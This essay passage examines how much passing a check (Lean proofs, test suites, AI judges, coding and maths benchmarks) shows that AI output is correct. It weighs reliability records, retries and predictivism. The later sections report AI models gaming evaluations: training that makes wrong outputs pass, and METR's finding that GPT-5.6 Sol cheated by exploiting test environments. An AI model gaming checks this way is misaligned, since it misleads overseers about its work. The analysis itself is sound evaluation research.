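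Tan tested the framework on a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft's wing, dividing the analysis into 17 units of work. An AI model wrote a program that generated the spar's shape, which passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. These checks covered only the geometric properties that Tan had written down. A person had to decide whether the design was adequate in other respects.

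The stress calculation went less smoothly. Conventional software calculates stress by dividing a part into a mesh of small pieces, and engineers repeat the calculation with finer meshes to see whether the answer stops changing much. Tan had decided in advance how much evidence of this to require. Some of the stress figures looked favourable but lacked that evidence, so Tan didn't count them as passes and referred them to engineering judgement. The 23 passes gave no reason to skip that step, since none of them concerned stress. Tan's study is a single trial by the framework's own author, and Tan doesn't claim that the spar is structurally safe.

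Software with proofs can also have bugs that the proofs don't cover. *log who watches the watchers* describes two bugs found in April 2026 when an automatic tool fed damaged files to lean-zip, a ZIP archive program with proofs in Lean. The first was in code the proofs hadn't covered. Lean-zip read a compressed file's size from the archive without checking that the size was correct, so a false size could stop the program from working. The second bug let a 156-byte file make the program write past the end of its allotted memory. That bug was in Lean's *runtime*, the code that every Lean program needs to run, which the proofs assumed was correct.

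### The checker's own record

A bug in Lean's runtime doesn't make Lean accept false theorems, but a bug in its kernel can. Every statement follows from a contradiction, so anyone who gets the kernel to accept one contradiction can get it to accept any statement.

People found several bugs of this kind in 2026. On July 22, Lean's developers announced a fix for one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (Lean release notes, 2026). The bug let a malicious program running alongside the kernel make the kernel accept anything. It didn't affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people or programs that may be dishonest. Six days later, they fixed another bug, found by Ramana Kumar, that did affect comparator. Lean 4.34.0 then fixed three more, which OpenAI had reported after using AI to attack the kernel. According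 to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), an OpenAI agent had used one of the three to prove a contradiction in two different ways.

An independent checker is the obvious defence, and one called nanoda didn't have the bug Kumar had found. But an older version of nanoda had an unrelated bug, and Kumar built a single proof that exploited both. *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* concludes that independent checking still works, because the proof needed separate bugs in two programs, but that users must keep both programs up to date.

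These exploits took deliberate effort, and an honest attempt at a proof is unlikely to produce one by accident. But they show that $f = 0$ is a claim about a piece of software. A passed check can't establish that claim, so the support for it has to be process evidence about the checker. For Lean, this includes the small size of the kernel, the number of people who have studied it, how quickly its developers repair faults, and the agreement of independent checkers. Count-catcher's developers tested it on more than 12 million certificates, many of which they had deliberately altered, and it accepted only those with the correct count.

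Redundancy therefore comes at the price of relying on something else's record. The exchange is usually a good one. A kernel is a far simpler object than an AI model, and whatever people learn about it applies to every proof it has checked, whereas each new AI model needs a record of its own. (Even a kernel without bugs would leave readers assuming that Lean's underlying logic is free of contradictions.)

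The kernel's good record helps only if the kernel did the checking. The tactic `native_decide`, which speeds up large calculations, relies on Lean's entire compiler, and compiler bugs have led to proofs of contradictions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) also describes a fault in Lean versions before 4.20.0 that let another tactic report success for a theorem that had never been through the ordinary kernel check. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, and a careful reader checks this list before accepting the claim "verified in Lean".

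### When the generator also writes the statement

Lean can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. An AI model that translates a problem into Lean and then solves it may therefore prove a different statement. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, the same model found the arguments, helped people write them up and produced the Lean versions.

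The simplest way for this to go wrong is through contradictory assumptions. If the lines before a theorem require a number to be both positive and negative, any conclusion follows, and the kernel will rightly accept the proof. Rute (2025) mentioned such assumptions in a discussion among Lean users, and said that tricks exploiting Lean's quirks had so far been rare.

A formal statement can also be true, sensible and easier than the problem people had in mind. In late 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean version of problem 124 on *Erdős Problems*, a website that collects the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The problem concerns certain sets of numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7. For that set, the question is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be made by adding distinct powers of 3, of 4 and of 7. In one version the powers may include $3^0$,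 $4^0$ and $7^0$, which all equal 1 and are useful for filling small gaps. A conjecture published in 1996 excludes these, along with any other small powers one chooses. Aristotle had proved the easier version. Erdős had asked that question too, so the Lean statement wasn't a mistranslation. But people who took the news to mean that the 1996 conjecture had been proved were wrong, and checking the proof with the kernel could not have revealed their mistake.

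Even when the formal theorem is the right one, its proof may not match the paper's. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and published both a written proof and a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the two in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They found that a lemma in the paper gives a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a certain function. The closest Lean result requires five, so it is weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument.

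Bastounis and colleagues explain how this can happen with a much smaller example. The polynomial $q(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of this fact, which factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT found the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid Lean proof. An AI model that keeps revising its code until Lean accepts it is not required to preserve the mistakes in the original, so a Lean proof can exist even if the written one is wrong.

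OpenAI's result may still be true. Bastounis and colleagues make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean version if it states the theorem faithfully, but anyone who wants to use the paper's stronger lemma in other work has to judge the written argument separately.

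Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical writing is harder than any task a computer can carry out. Their result concerns translation in general, and a person can still read one statement carefully. The theorem in *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* rests on four short definitions, so an expert can compare it with the original conjecture much faster than they could follow the proof.

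Sometimes it is hard to agree on what the original problem was. In October 2026 OpenAI said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, and a committee of physicists examined the material. *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, a critical blog post, says their assessments mostly confirmed that the Lean code matches the claims in ordinary language. The post disputes supporters' claim that the result solves half of the well-known prize problem about the theory. Checking the code against the written claims can't settle that dispute, which is about whether the claims answer the question mathematicians were asking.

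Comparing every definition in a large body of work with its source may take more time than anyone has, and people then rely on who made the translation. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Meta claimed in a May 2026 paper to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, but that the result was full of errors. Experts were satisfied with later translations by Anthropic and the start-up Axiom Math. Someone who wants to build on a definition they haven't compared with the textbook has good reason to care which of these libraries it came from.

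### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Only some of the results in the 722 papers that OpenAI released on October 6, 2026 have a formal proof. The papers cover 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems that the company had given its model. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said that it was publishing Lean versions of many of the proofs and would add others as it obtained them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42 percent, while Quanta Magazine later put it at about a third.

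Errors appeared almost at once. OpenAI withdrew the three papers with the sign error within a day and revised 14 others, some to repair a proof and others to correct a statement. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks most of the results will prove correct or repairable. He is concerned about the proofs without a Lean version, which are more than half of the total.

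When a result has a Lean proof and experts have checked its formal statement against the original problem, the model's record adds almost no assurance. The model's failures on some 3,600 other problems don't make the theorem less certain. However, Leech and colleagues noted on October 10 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. Until somebody does, a reader who relies on one of these theorems is also relying on the model's ability to translate problems accurately, and a record of its past translations would be useful evidence about that ability.

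For papers without a Lean proof, the record matters more directly. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which could help show how it failed. The success rate of about 9 percent (372 of 4,000 problems) doesn't show this. If the model usually recognized that it was stuck and said so, it could still be right nearly every time it claims a proof. If it usually produced a confident but wrong proof, and something else had to filter these out before publication, then the reliability of the released papers depends on how well that filtering worked.

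A referee who reads an unformalized paper is also checking the output. But Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford University mathematician who helps run First Proof, a test of AI models on research mathematics, told Scientific American that judging the answers had proved very difficult. The models made mistakes that no person who understood the terminology would make. Referees have learned where to look for errors by reading proofs written by people, so they may miss the kinds of errors that no colleague has made.

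## How much a reliability record adds when the check can be wrong

When a test suite or a referee lets some wrong outputs through, the generator's record can still help predict whether an output that passed is correct. Suppose two AI models each write a program for the same job, and both programs pass the same tests. One model gets one program in ten right and the other nine in ten. The tests pass 95 percent of correct programs and 5 percent of wrong ones, whichever model wrote them. After passing, the first model's program is 68 percent likely to be correct, and the second's 99.4 percent.

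A stricter test suite that passes only one wrong program in 1,000 brings the two much closer together. The table shows how likely a passing output is to be correct, with $s = 0.95$ throughout.

| Base accuracy ($p$) | After a pass, $f = 0.05$ | After a pass, $f = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 91% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.1% |
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 99.4% | 99.99% |

In terms of odds, though, neither test suite narrows the difference between the two models. Before the tests, the odds of a correct program were 9 to 1 for the better model and 1 to 9 for the other, so the better model's odds were 81 times as high. A pass multiplies both by the same likelihood ratio, $s/f$. This ratio is 19 for the first suite, which gives odds of 171 to 1 and about 2.1 to 1, and 950 for the stricter suite. In both cases the better model's odds are still 81 times as high. The same is true of any check that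 sometimes passes wrong outputs, as long as it errs equally often on both models' work.

The gap in probability does shrink, from 80 percentage points before the tests to 32 after the first suite and less than 1 after the stricter one. Whether the remaining gap matters depends on how much harm a wrong program would do. If a wrong program costs its user $100, choosing the better model's program saves 93 cents on average, even though both programs have passed the stricter suite. If it costs $10 million, the choice saves about $93,000.

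When success is rare, a record can also matter more after a check than before it, because a pass can widen the gap between two models. On a very hard task, one model might be right 1 percent of the time and another 10 percent, a gap of 9 points. After a pass with $f = 0.05$, the first model's output has a 16 percent chance of being right and the second's has a 68 percent chance, a gap of 52 points.

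A reliability record also matters when an output fails the check. A program that fails the first test suite still has a 32 percent chance of being correct if it came from the better model, but only a 0.6 percent chance if it came from the worse one. In the first case, it is worth checking whether the test was wrong.

### Trying again until something passes

AI models are cheap to run, so a user whose first output fails can ask for another. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering each of 500 easy problems correctly on any attempt and a 1 percent chance for each of 500 hard ones, and a check passes every correct answer and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the model tries each problem once, about 482 answers pass, of which 455, or 94 percent, are correct. If it retries every problem until an answer passes, all 1,000 problems get a passing answer, but about 581, or 58 percent, are correct.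 The retries add about 125 correct answers and 390 wrong ones.

Nearly all of the damage comes from the hard problems. On each try at one, the model has a 1 percent chance of answering correctly and a 5 percent chance of giving a wrong answer that passes the check, so the first answer to pass is usually wrong.

The number of tries is therefore process evidence. In this example, an answer that passed on the first try is 94 percent likely to be correct, compared with 67 percent for the second try and 28 percent for the third. The failed tries matter only because they suggest that the problem is hard. Somebody who already knew that would learn nothing from them, and with a sound check they wouldn't matter at all. But a user who sees only the passing answer can't adjust for the failed tries unless someone tells them how many there were.

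In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied retries on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few tests, and other researchers later wrote far more thorough ones. Stroebl and his co-authors used the original tests as the check and the thorough tests to decide which programs were correct. They collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

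One task was to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. A model called CodeGen wrote one that also cut off everything after the decimal point, so 2.5 became 2. The function passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For some models, passing programs were correct less often than the first attempts of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model then among the strongest. No number of retries could have raised those models to GPT-4o's accuracy, because retrying produces more passing programs without making each one more likely to be correct.

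Stroebl and colleagues also asked when a user should stop trying. If a wrong program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, it was best to stop after at most five tries with any of the four models they compared, even if trying cost nothing. If the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all.

They also modeled the results by dividing the tasks into easy and hard ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, 58 percent of the HumanEval tasks were easy, and it solved those 87 percent of the time. It solved the hard ones 13 percent of the time. The check passed every correct program and a quarter of wrong ones. These figures imply that 84 percent of the programs that passed on a first try were correct, but only 72 percent would be if Llama retried every task until something passed. The models in the study are long out of date, but the effect requires only a fallible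 check and a mix of easy and hard tasks.

A more recent experiment measured a check's errors directly on mathematical problems. In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted problems by how many attempts a model needed to pass an automatic check, then had human experts mark a sample of the passing answers. The experts rejected 28 percent of the answers that took two attempts, 35 percent of those that took three or four, and 49 percent of those that took five to eight. Two AI models that marked the answers were more lenient, rejecting only 24 and 13 percent in the last group. Relying on either model would have put the check's error rate in that group at less than half the experts' figure.

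Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a correct answer. If a model makes $N$ independent tries at one problem, and the user picks at random from the answers that pass, the chance is

$$\frac{ps}{r}\left(1-(1-r)^N\right), \qquad r = ps + (1-p)f.$$

$r$ is the probability that a single try passes. The part in brackets is the probability that at least one try passes, and it approaches 1 as $N$ grows. The fraction in front is the probability that a passing answer is correct, and more tries don't change it. For a hard problem in the example, this fraction is 17 percent, so the chance of success can't exceed 17 percent.

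A check that sometimes passes wrong answers lowers the chance of success by at most $N \times f$ compared with an otherwise identical check that never does, where $N$ is the number of tries and $f$ is the chance that the check passes a wrong answer. With ten tries, the reduction is at most one percentage point if $f = 0.001$ and at most 50 if $f = 0.05$.

The formula also shows why an average success rate is a poor guide to what retries can achieve. Iyengar reports that a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, solved competition problems 27 percent of the time on average. If every problem had been equally hard, ten tries would have produced at least one correct answer for 96 percent of them. The actual figure was 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

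### Asking more judges

One possible remedy is a second check. If both checks have $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$ and make their mistakes independently, passing both multiplies the odds that a program is correct by $19 \times 19 = 361$. A program from the model that is right one time in ten would then be 98 percent likely to be correct, compared with 68 percent after one check.

Different checks tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, were each accepted as correct by at least six of eight AI judges. A seventh or eighth judge adds little when a wrong answer is that convincing.

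A majority vote among more judges can make a pass less trustworthy. Suppose each judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers, and four in ten wrong answers fool three quarters of the judges while the other six in ten fool none. A single judge then passes 30 percent of wrong answers, so a pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.9/0.3, or 3. A very large panel passes practically every correct answer, because most judges recognize it, but it also passes all the wrong answers that fool most judges. Its false-pass rate is 40 percent, so a pass multiplies the odds by only 2.5.

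A pass from a vote is less trustworthy than a pass from a single judge if voting raises $f$ by a larger factor than $s$. In Iyengar's data, this happened with AI judges on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

Better ways of combining judges recover some of the accuracy that voting loses. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) tested Weaver, a method that combines many unreliable checks. On one set of college-level questions, curves fitted to a small model's results level off at 74 percent correct for a majority vote among its answers, 81 percent for a simple combination of the checks and 85 percent for Weaver. The figure would be 99 percent if a correct answer were always picked when the model had produced one, so even with Weaver, the checks fail to identify many of the model's correct answers.

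*FUSE* (2026), which presents a way to combine judges without human-labelled answers, points out that how good a judge is can also depend on the question. A single pair of values for $s$ and $f$ may therefore overstate how good judges are on the questions they tend to get wrong.

Measuring these rates on a sample is better than guessing them. Iyengar uses a small set of tasks with known answers to estimate how often the models succeed and how often the checks err, then uses those estimates to choose how many tries to make, which models to use and how much checking to do. On new tasks, this method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible choice, while every fixed rule Iyengar tried, such as always using the strongest model, lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The sample is process evidence about the generator and the check together.

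### Faults in real tests

Audits of the tests that developers use to compare AI models show that real checks can be far from the tidy rates in these examples. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in real software and pass tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these tasks, chosen because OpenAI's model o3 hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

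The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 tasks. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that the task didn't mention. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, so a program that solved the problem but used another name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests covered features that the task hadn't asked for. Both faults lower the true-pass rate $s$. Tasks that a strong model keeps failing are more likely than others to be faulty, so the figure for the whole set is probably much lower. The faulty tasks they found, about 82, make up 16 percent of the 500.

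A pass on such a task may be a bad sign. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting that the task description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew about the setting from the software's release notes. Its success was better evidence of what it had seen in training than of its programming skill.

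OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its 731 public tasks are broken. Many have tests that are too strict or instructions that leave out something the tests require. Others have tests that check too little, so an incomplete program can pass, which raises the false-pass rate $f$. The best models' pass rate had reached 80.3 percent, so at least roughly a tenth of all the tasks must have been both broken and passed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit posted on LessWrong, found that 15 to 24 percent of the tasks were unsolvable because of ambiguities or tests that were too narrow.

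AI models now write checks too, and failures can be spread very unevenly among these checks. In *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of checks written by AI models, about a third of the 222 checks in one batch rejected every output they received, right or wrong. These checks had a true-pass rate of zero and produced more than 93 percent of all the wrongful rejections. Most of the others rarely rejected good work, so an average value of $s$ would hide the difference. A user can discover a check that rejects everything by running it on an output known to be correct.

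Even a mathematical question with a single final answer can be marked wrongly if the answer supplied is wrong. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version released on June 12 addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

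An error in the reference answer mainly lowers $s$, because correct solutions then fail the check. A wrong solution passes only if it reaches the same wrong answer, which is unlikely by chance but more likely if the model makes the same mistake as the problem's author. Correct solutions can also fail when the reference answer is right. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that automatic checkers for mathematics often recognize only some of the valid responses.

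Faulty tests distort the records that people later use as process evidence. The share of outputs that pass is $ps + (1-p)f$, which equals $p$ only if the two kinds of error cancel out. With $s = 0.95$ and $f = 0.05$, a model that is right 90 percent of the time passes 86 percent of its tests, and one that is right 10 percent of the time passes 14 percent. Someone who read those pass rates as base accuracies would conclude that the better model's odds of being right are 38 times the other's, when they are actually 81 times.

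### Code that passes but nobody would accept

The number of false passes a test produces also depends on what the user means by "correct". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified. Most of the changes had passed the tests, and the reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written them. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed, even after adjusting for the maintainers' own inconsistency.

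Some of the refused changes didn't solve the problem or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first kind counts as a false pass if "correct" means that the change fixes the problem, but both kinds count if it means that the change is good enough to include in the software.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. METR found that the tests had rejected a valid change on only one of those issues. OpenAI found many more wrongful rejections, but it had chosen to examine tasks that o3 often failed.

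Which model wrote a change still matters after the tests to anyone deciding whether to accept it. In METR's study, the maintainers objected to code quality considerably more often for GPT-5 than for the newer Anthropic models. The newest of those, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved on its predecessor mainly in code quality. The tests did not measure code quality. Current models may do better, and the models in the study had no chance to revise their work in response to comments, as a human programmer usually would.

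### How often human reviewers are wrong

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. If all 47 deserved to be accepted, the maintainers' true-pass rate was 0.68.

That is probably too harsh. The reviewers worked without some of their usual automatic tools, and a project's standards can change over time. They also rated about 85 percent of these older changes as at least four fifths of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections may have been over minor problems.

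A refusal from a reviewer like this is only weak evidence that a change is bad. Suppose the reviewer also passes 5 percent of bad changes. A refusal then reduces the odds that a change is good to about a third of what they were. A refused change is still 75 percent likely to be good if nine in ten of the model's changes are good, but only 4 percent likely if one in ten is. A project that rejected every refused change without a second look would lose a lot of good work from the better model.

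Reviewers also let bad work through. For SWE-bench Verified, three experts independently examined each of 1,699 candidate tasks so that OpenAI could remove the faulty ones. At least 82 faulty tasks still got into the final 500. Even if all 1,199 excluded tasks were faulty, the screening missed 82 of 1,281 faulty tasks, or about 6 percent, and it missed a larger share if many of the excluded tasks were sound. The experts who vetted FrontierMath missed errors in a larger share of its final set than the reviewers of SWE-bench Verified did in theirs.

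When reviewers disagree, it isn't always clear who is wrong. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task in SWE-bench Pro, and several AI agents did the same, with a researcher assessing the agents' findings. The engineers judged 249 tasks to be broken, while the agents and the researcher counted 200. The two groups disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 percent of all tasks, and the agents and the researcher in 4.1 percent. Estimates of $f$ for these tests would therefore differ considerably depending on which review was used.

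### Do better models make mistakes that are harder to catch?

The rule that a check leaves the ratio between two models' odds unchanged depends on the check being equally likely to pass a wrong output from either model. Iyengar found that this is often not the case. On three collections of programming tasks, wrong programs from more capable models passed the tests more often than wrong programs from less capable ones. This is compatible with the finding that a larger share of a weak model's passing programs are wrong, because a weak model writes so many more wrong programs.

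Suppose a weaker model is right 30 percent of the time and a stronger one 90 percent. Suppose also that the check passes all correct outputs, along with 10 percent of the weaker model's wrong outputs and 30 percent of the stronger model's, perhaps because the stronger model's errors are subtler. Before the check, the stronger model's odds of being right are 21 times the weaker model's. After a pass, its output is 97 percent likely to be correct and the weaker model's 81 percent, so its odds are now 7 times as high. The stronger model's record still adds some assurance, but a user who assumed that the check caught both models' mistakes equally well would trust the stronger model too much. Its advantage would disappear if its wrong outputs passed 21 times as often as the weaker model's.

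## When outputs have been shaped to pass the check

A stronger model's mistakes may get past a check because they are subtler. Training can also make mistakes more likely to pass. If developers reward a model whenever its program passes a certain test suite, the model may get better at writing correct programs, which usually pass, but it may also get better at writing incorrect programs that pass. Both changes raise its pass rate, but the second makes a pass weaker evidence that the program is correct.

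Training on the check adds a direct arrow to the earlier graph:

$$\text{generator} \rightarrow \text{check result}.$$

The rates $s$ and $f$ then depend on the generator, $G$, as well as on the check:

$$\text{odds after a pass} = \frac{p_G}{1-p_G} \times \frac{s_G}{f_G}$$

Process evidence now helps with the second fraction, which is what a pass is worth, as well as with the first.

Suppose that generator A is right 90 percent of the time, but its developers trained it on the check, and half of its wrong outputs now pass. Generator B is right only half the time, but nobody trained it on the check, and only 5 percent of its wrong outputs pass. The check passes 95 percent of correct outputs from either generator. Of 1,000 outputs from A, 855 correct ones and 50 wrong ones pass, so a passing output is 94.5 percent likely to be correct. Of 1,000 outputs from B, 475 correct ones and 25 wrong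 ones pass, so a passing output is 95 percent likely to be correct, slightly more than for A even though B is right far less often.

A user who knew A's accuracy but not how its developers had trained it would assume that $f = 0.05$ and put the probability that a passing output is correct at 99.4 percent. Wrong outputs would appear among the passes more than nine times as often as the user expected.

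A's record of passes wouldn't reveal the problem. If training changed only the false-pass rate, A's pass rate rose from 86 to 90.5 percent. It would have risen by the same amount if A's accuracy had improved from 90 to 95 percent and $f$ had stayed at 0.05. Someone has to check the outputs in a different way to find out which happened.

Training can't raise the false-pass rate of a sound check, but it can push a generator towards unwanted outputs that the specification doesn't rule out, such as the empty list that passes the weak sorting test.

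### Theories built to fit the data

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the seventeenth century. A scientist can propose a theory and then find that new data agree with it, or can build a theory to fit data already known. *Predictivism* is the view that the same data support the same theory more strongly in the first case.

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, defends it with an example. One person watches 99 tosses of a coin, lists the results, and adds that toss 100 will be heads. Another person lists 100 results before any toss, also ending with heads, and the first 99 tosses match the list. Both people state the same hypothesis, and the same 99 tosses support it. Yet the people Maher asked put the probability of heads on toss 100 at about 1/2 in the first case and nearly 1 in the second.

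Maher argues that the correct predictions are evidence of a reliable method. Someone guessing would get 99 tosses right about once in $6 \times 10^{29}$ attempts. Even if we had thought that only one person in a trillion could predict coin tosses, luck would be a far less likely explanation than that ability. Repeating results that are already known is not evidence of the ability to predict them.

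Both lists passed the check of fitting the 99 tosses. For the person who had already seen the tosses, $s$ and $f$ are both 1, because the list was going to fit whichever way the last toss went, so passing leaves the probability of the hypothesis at 1/2. For the person who predicted them, a wrong list had almost no chance of passing.

Maher's proof requires some uncertainty about the method. If we knew that both people were guessing, or that both were infallible, it wouldn't matter who had seen the tosses.

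Maher's historical case is Dmitri Mendeleyev's table of the chemical elements. In 1871 the table covered 62 known elements, and Mendeleyev described three more that would fill its gaps. Chemists were sceptical. After two of the three were discovered, scientists became much more confident about the third, and the Royal Society gave Mendeleyev a medal before it was found. Because going from 62 elements to 64 adds little data, Maher concludes that the two successes impressed people because they were predictions, and so made Mendeleyev's method look reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* reports that Stephen Brush thinks it mattered to the table's acceptance that the predictions came before the discoveries, while Eric Scerri and John Worrall dispute this.

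On the opposing view, only the theory and the data count. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought that a theory that makes successful predictions usually had good reasons behind it already, and that a theory built only to fit the data lacks them. The philosopher Colin Howson made the point with probabilities. Suppose two theories are each 20 percent likely. The first predicts a certain measurement outright. The second contains an adjustable number with ten equally likely values, only one of which gives that measurement. The version with the right value was only 2 percent likely before the measurement, so afterwards the first theory is ten times as probable as the second. Anyone can work this out from the theories without considering what the scientists knew or when they knew it.

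Marc Lange changes the coin example so that the 99 results strictly alternate between heads and tails. If both people predict that the pattern will continue, there is little reason to trust one more than the other, because everyone can see the pattern. Similarly, one computer program may pass its tests by following a general rule, and another by storing the answer to each test. Someone who can read a program and see which it does has much less need to know how the model that wrote it was trained.

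Worrall also denies that timing matters. He thinks how data support a theory depends on whether anyone needed them to build it. For example, physicists can calculate the wavelength of a sodium lamp's light from the pattern of light and dark bands it produces. The bands then support the claim about the wavelength only if there is separate evidence that light is a wave. In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, Worrall argues that Maher's account is best read as a less well-formulated version of his own.

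Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that building a theory from data is a fault only when the method fails to guard against *overfitting*. Measurements contain random errors, so a curve that passes through every point has usually captured some of the errors too, and it will predict new points badly. One safeguard is a score that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike devised:

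$$\text{score} = \log \Pr(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting curve}) - k$$

Here $k$ is how many numbers the scientist could adjust to improve the fit. A curve with ten adjustable numbers gets a better overall score than a curve with three only if its first term is better by more than 7.

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers from all of it. If we can see both theories and compute their scores, it doesn't matter which of them made predictions. Otherwise, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no comparable evidence about Annie.

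Fitting can also be harmless. Deborah Mayo, who judges a test by how unlikely a false hypothesis is to pass it, gives the example of a class's average exam score. The teacher calculates the average from the scores, so it fits them. But a wrong average would not fit, which makes the fit excellent evidence that the average is right. In the notation for checks, $f$ is zero even though the teacher built the answer to pass.

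The strongest claim for prediction comes from Roger White, who in 2003 compared a theorist to an archer. If a theorist didn't design a theory to fit the data, its fit is a sign of good aim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, White thinks this matters even to someone who has all the scientific evidence, because nobody can fully tell how reliable our methods of assessing evidence are, and a successful prediction gives some reason to trust those methods.

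Whether or not White is right about ideal observers, most people who use an AI model's work are far from ideal. Someone who could read and understand every line of the new Bun would be close to the position Keynes and Howson describe, and could look for overfitting directly. A user who knows only that it passed a million assertions has to ask whether Claude could see those assertions while it worked, and what Claude changed when one failed. Even opponents of predictivism could accept this. One of them, Robin Collins, grants that we can learn something about a theory's structure from the fact that it predicted its data.

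New data can still refute a theory that was fitted to old data. But a model trained on thousands of tests of one kind may have learned what such tests usually miss, so a wrong output may pass even a new test of that kind that the model was not trained on.

### Passing without doing the task

A model's *time horizon*, as METR measures it, is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated cheating. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. It detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

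METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting the same attempts as successes gives over 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, but removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares this to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and more than 3,000 for the same person in boots.

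The lowest figure, 11.3 hours, could be too low, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. It could also be too high, because METR may have missed some of the cheating and counted it as success. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

To judge GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, METR fell back on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI. These led it to believe that the model was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR used this process evidence to decide how to interpret the passes.

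METR believes that the instructions and exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so a false-pass rate measured under one set of instructions may not hold under another.

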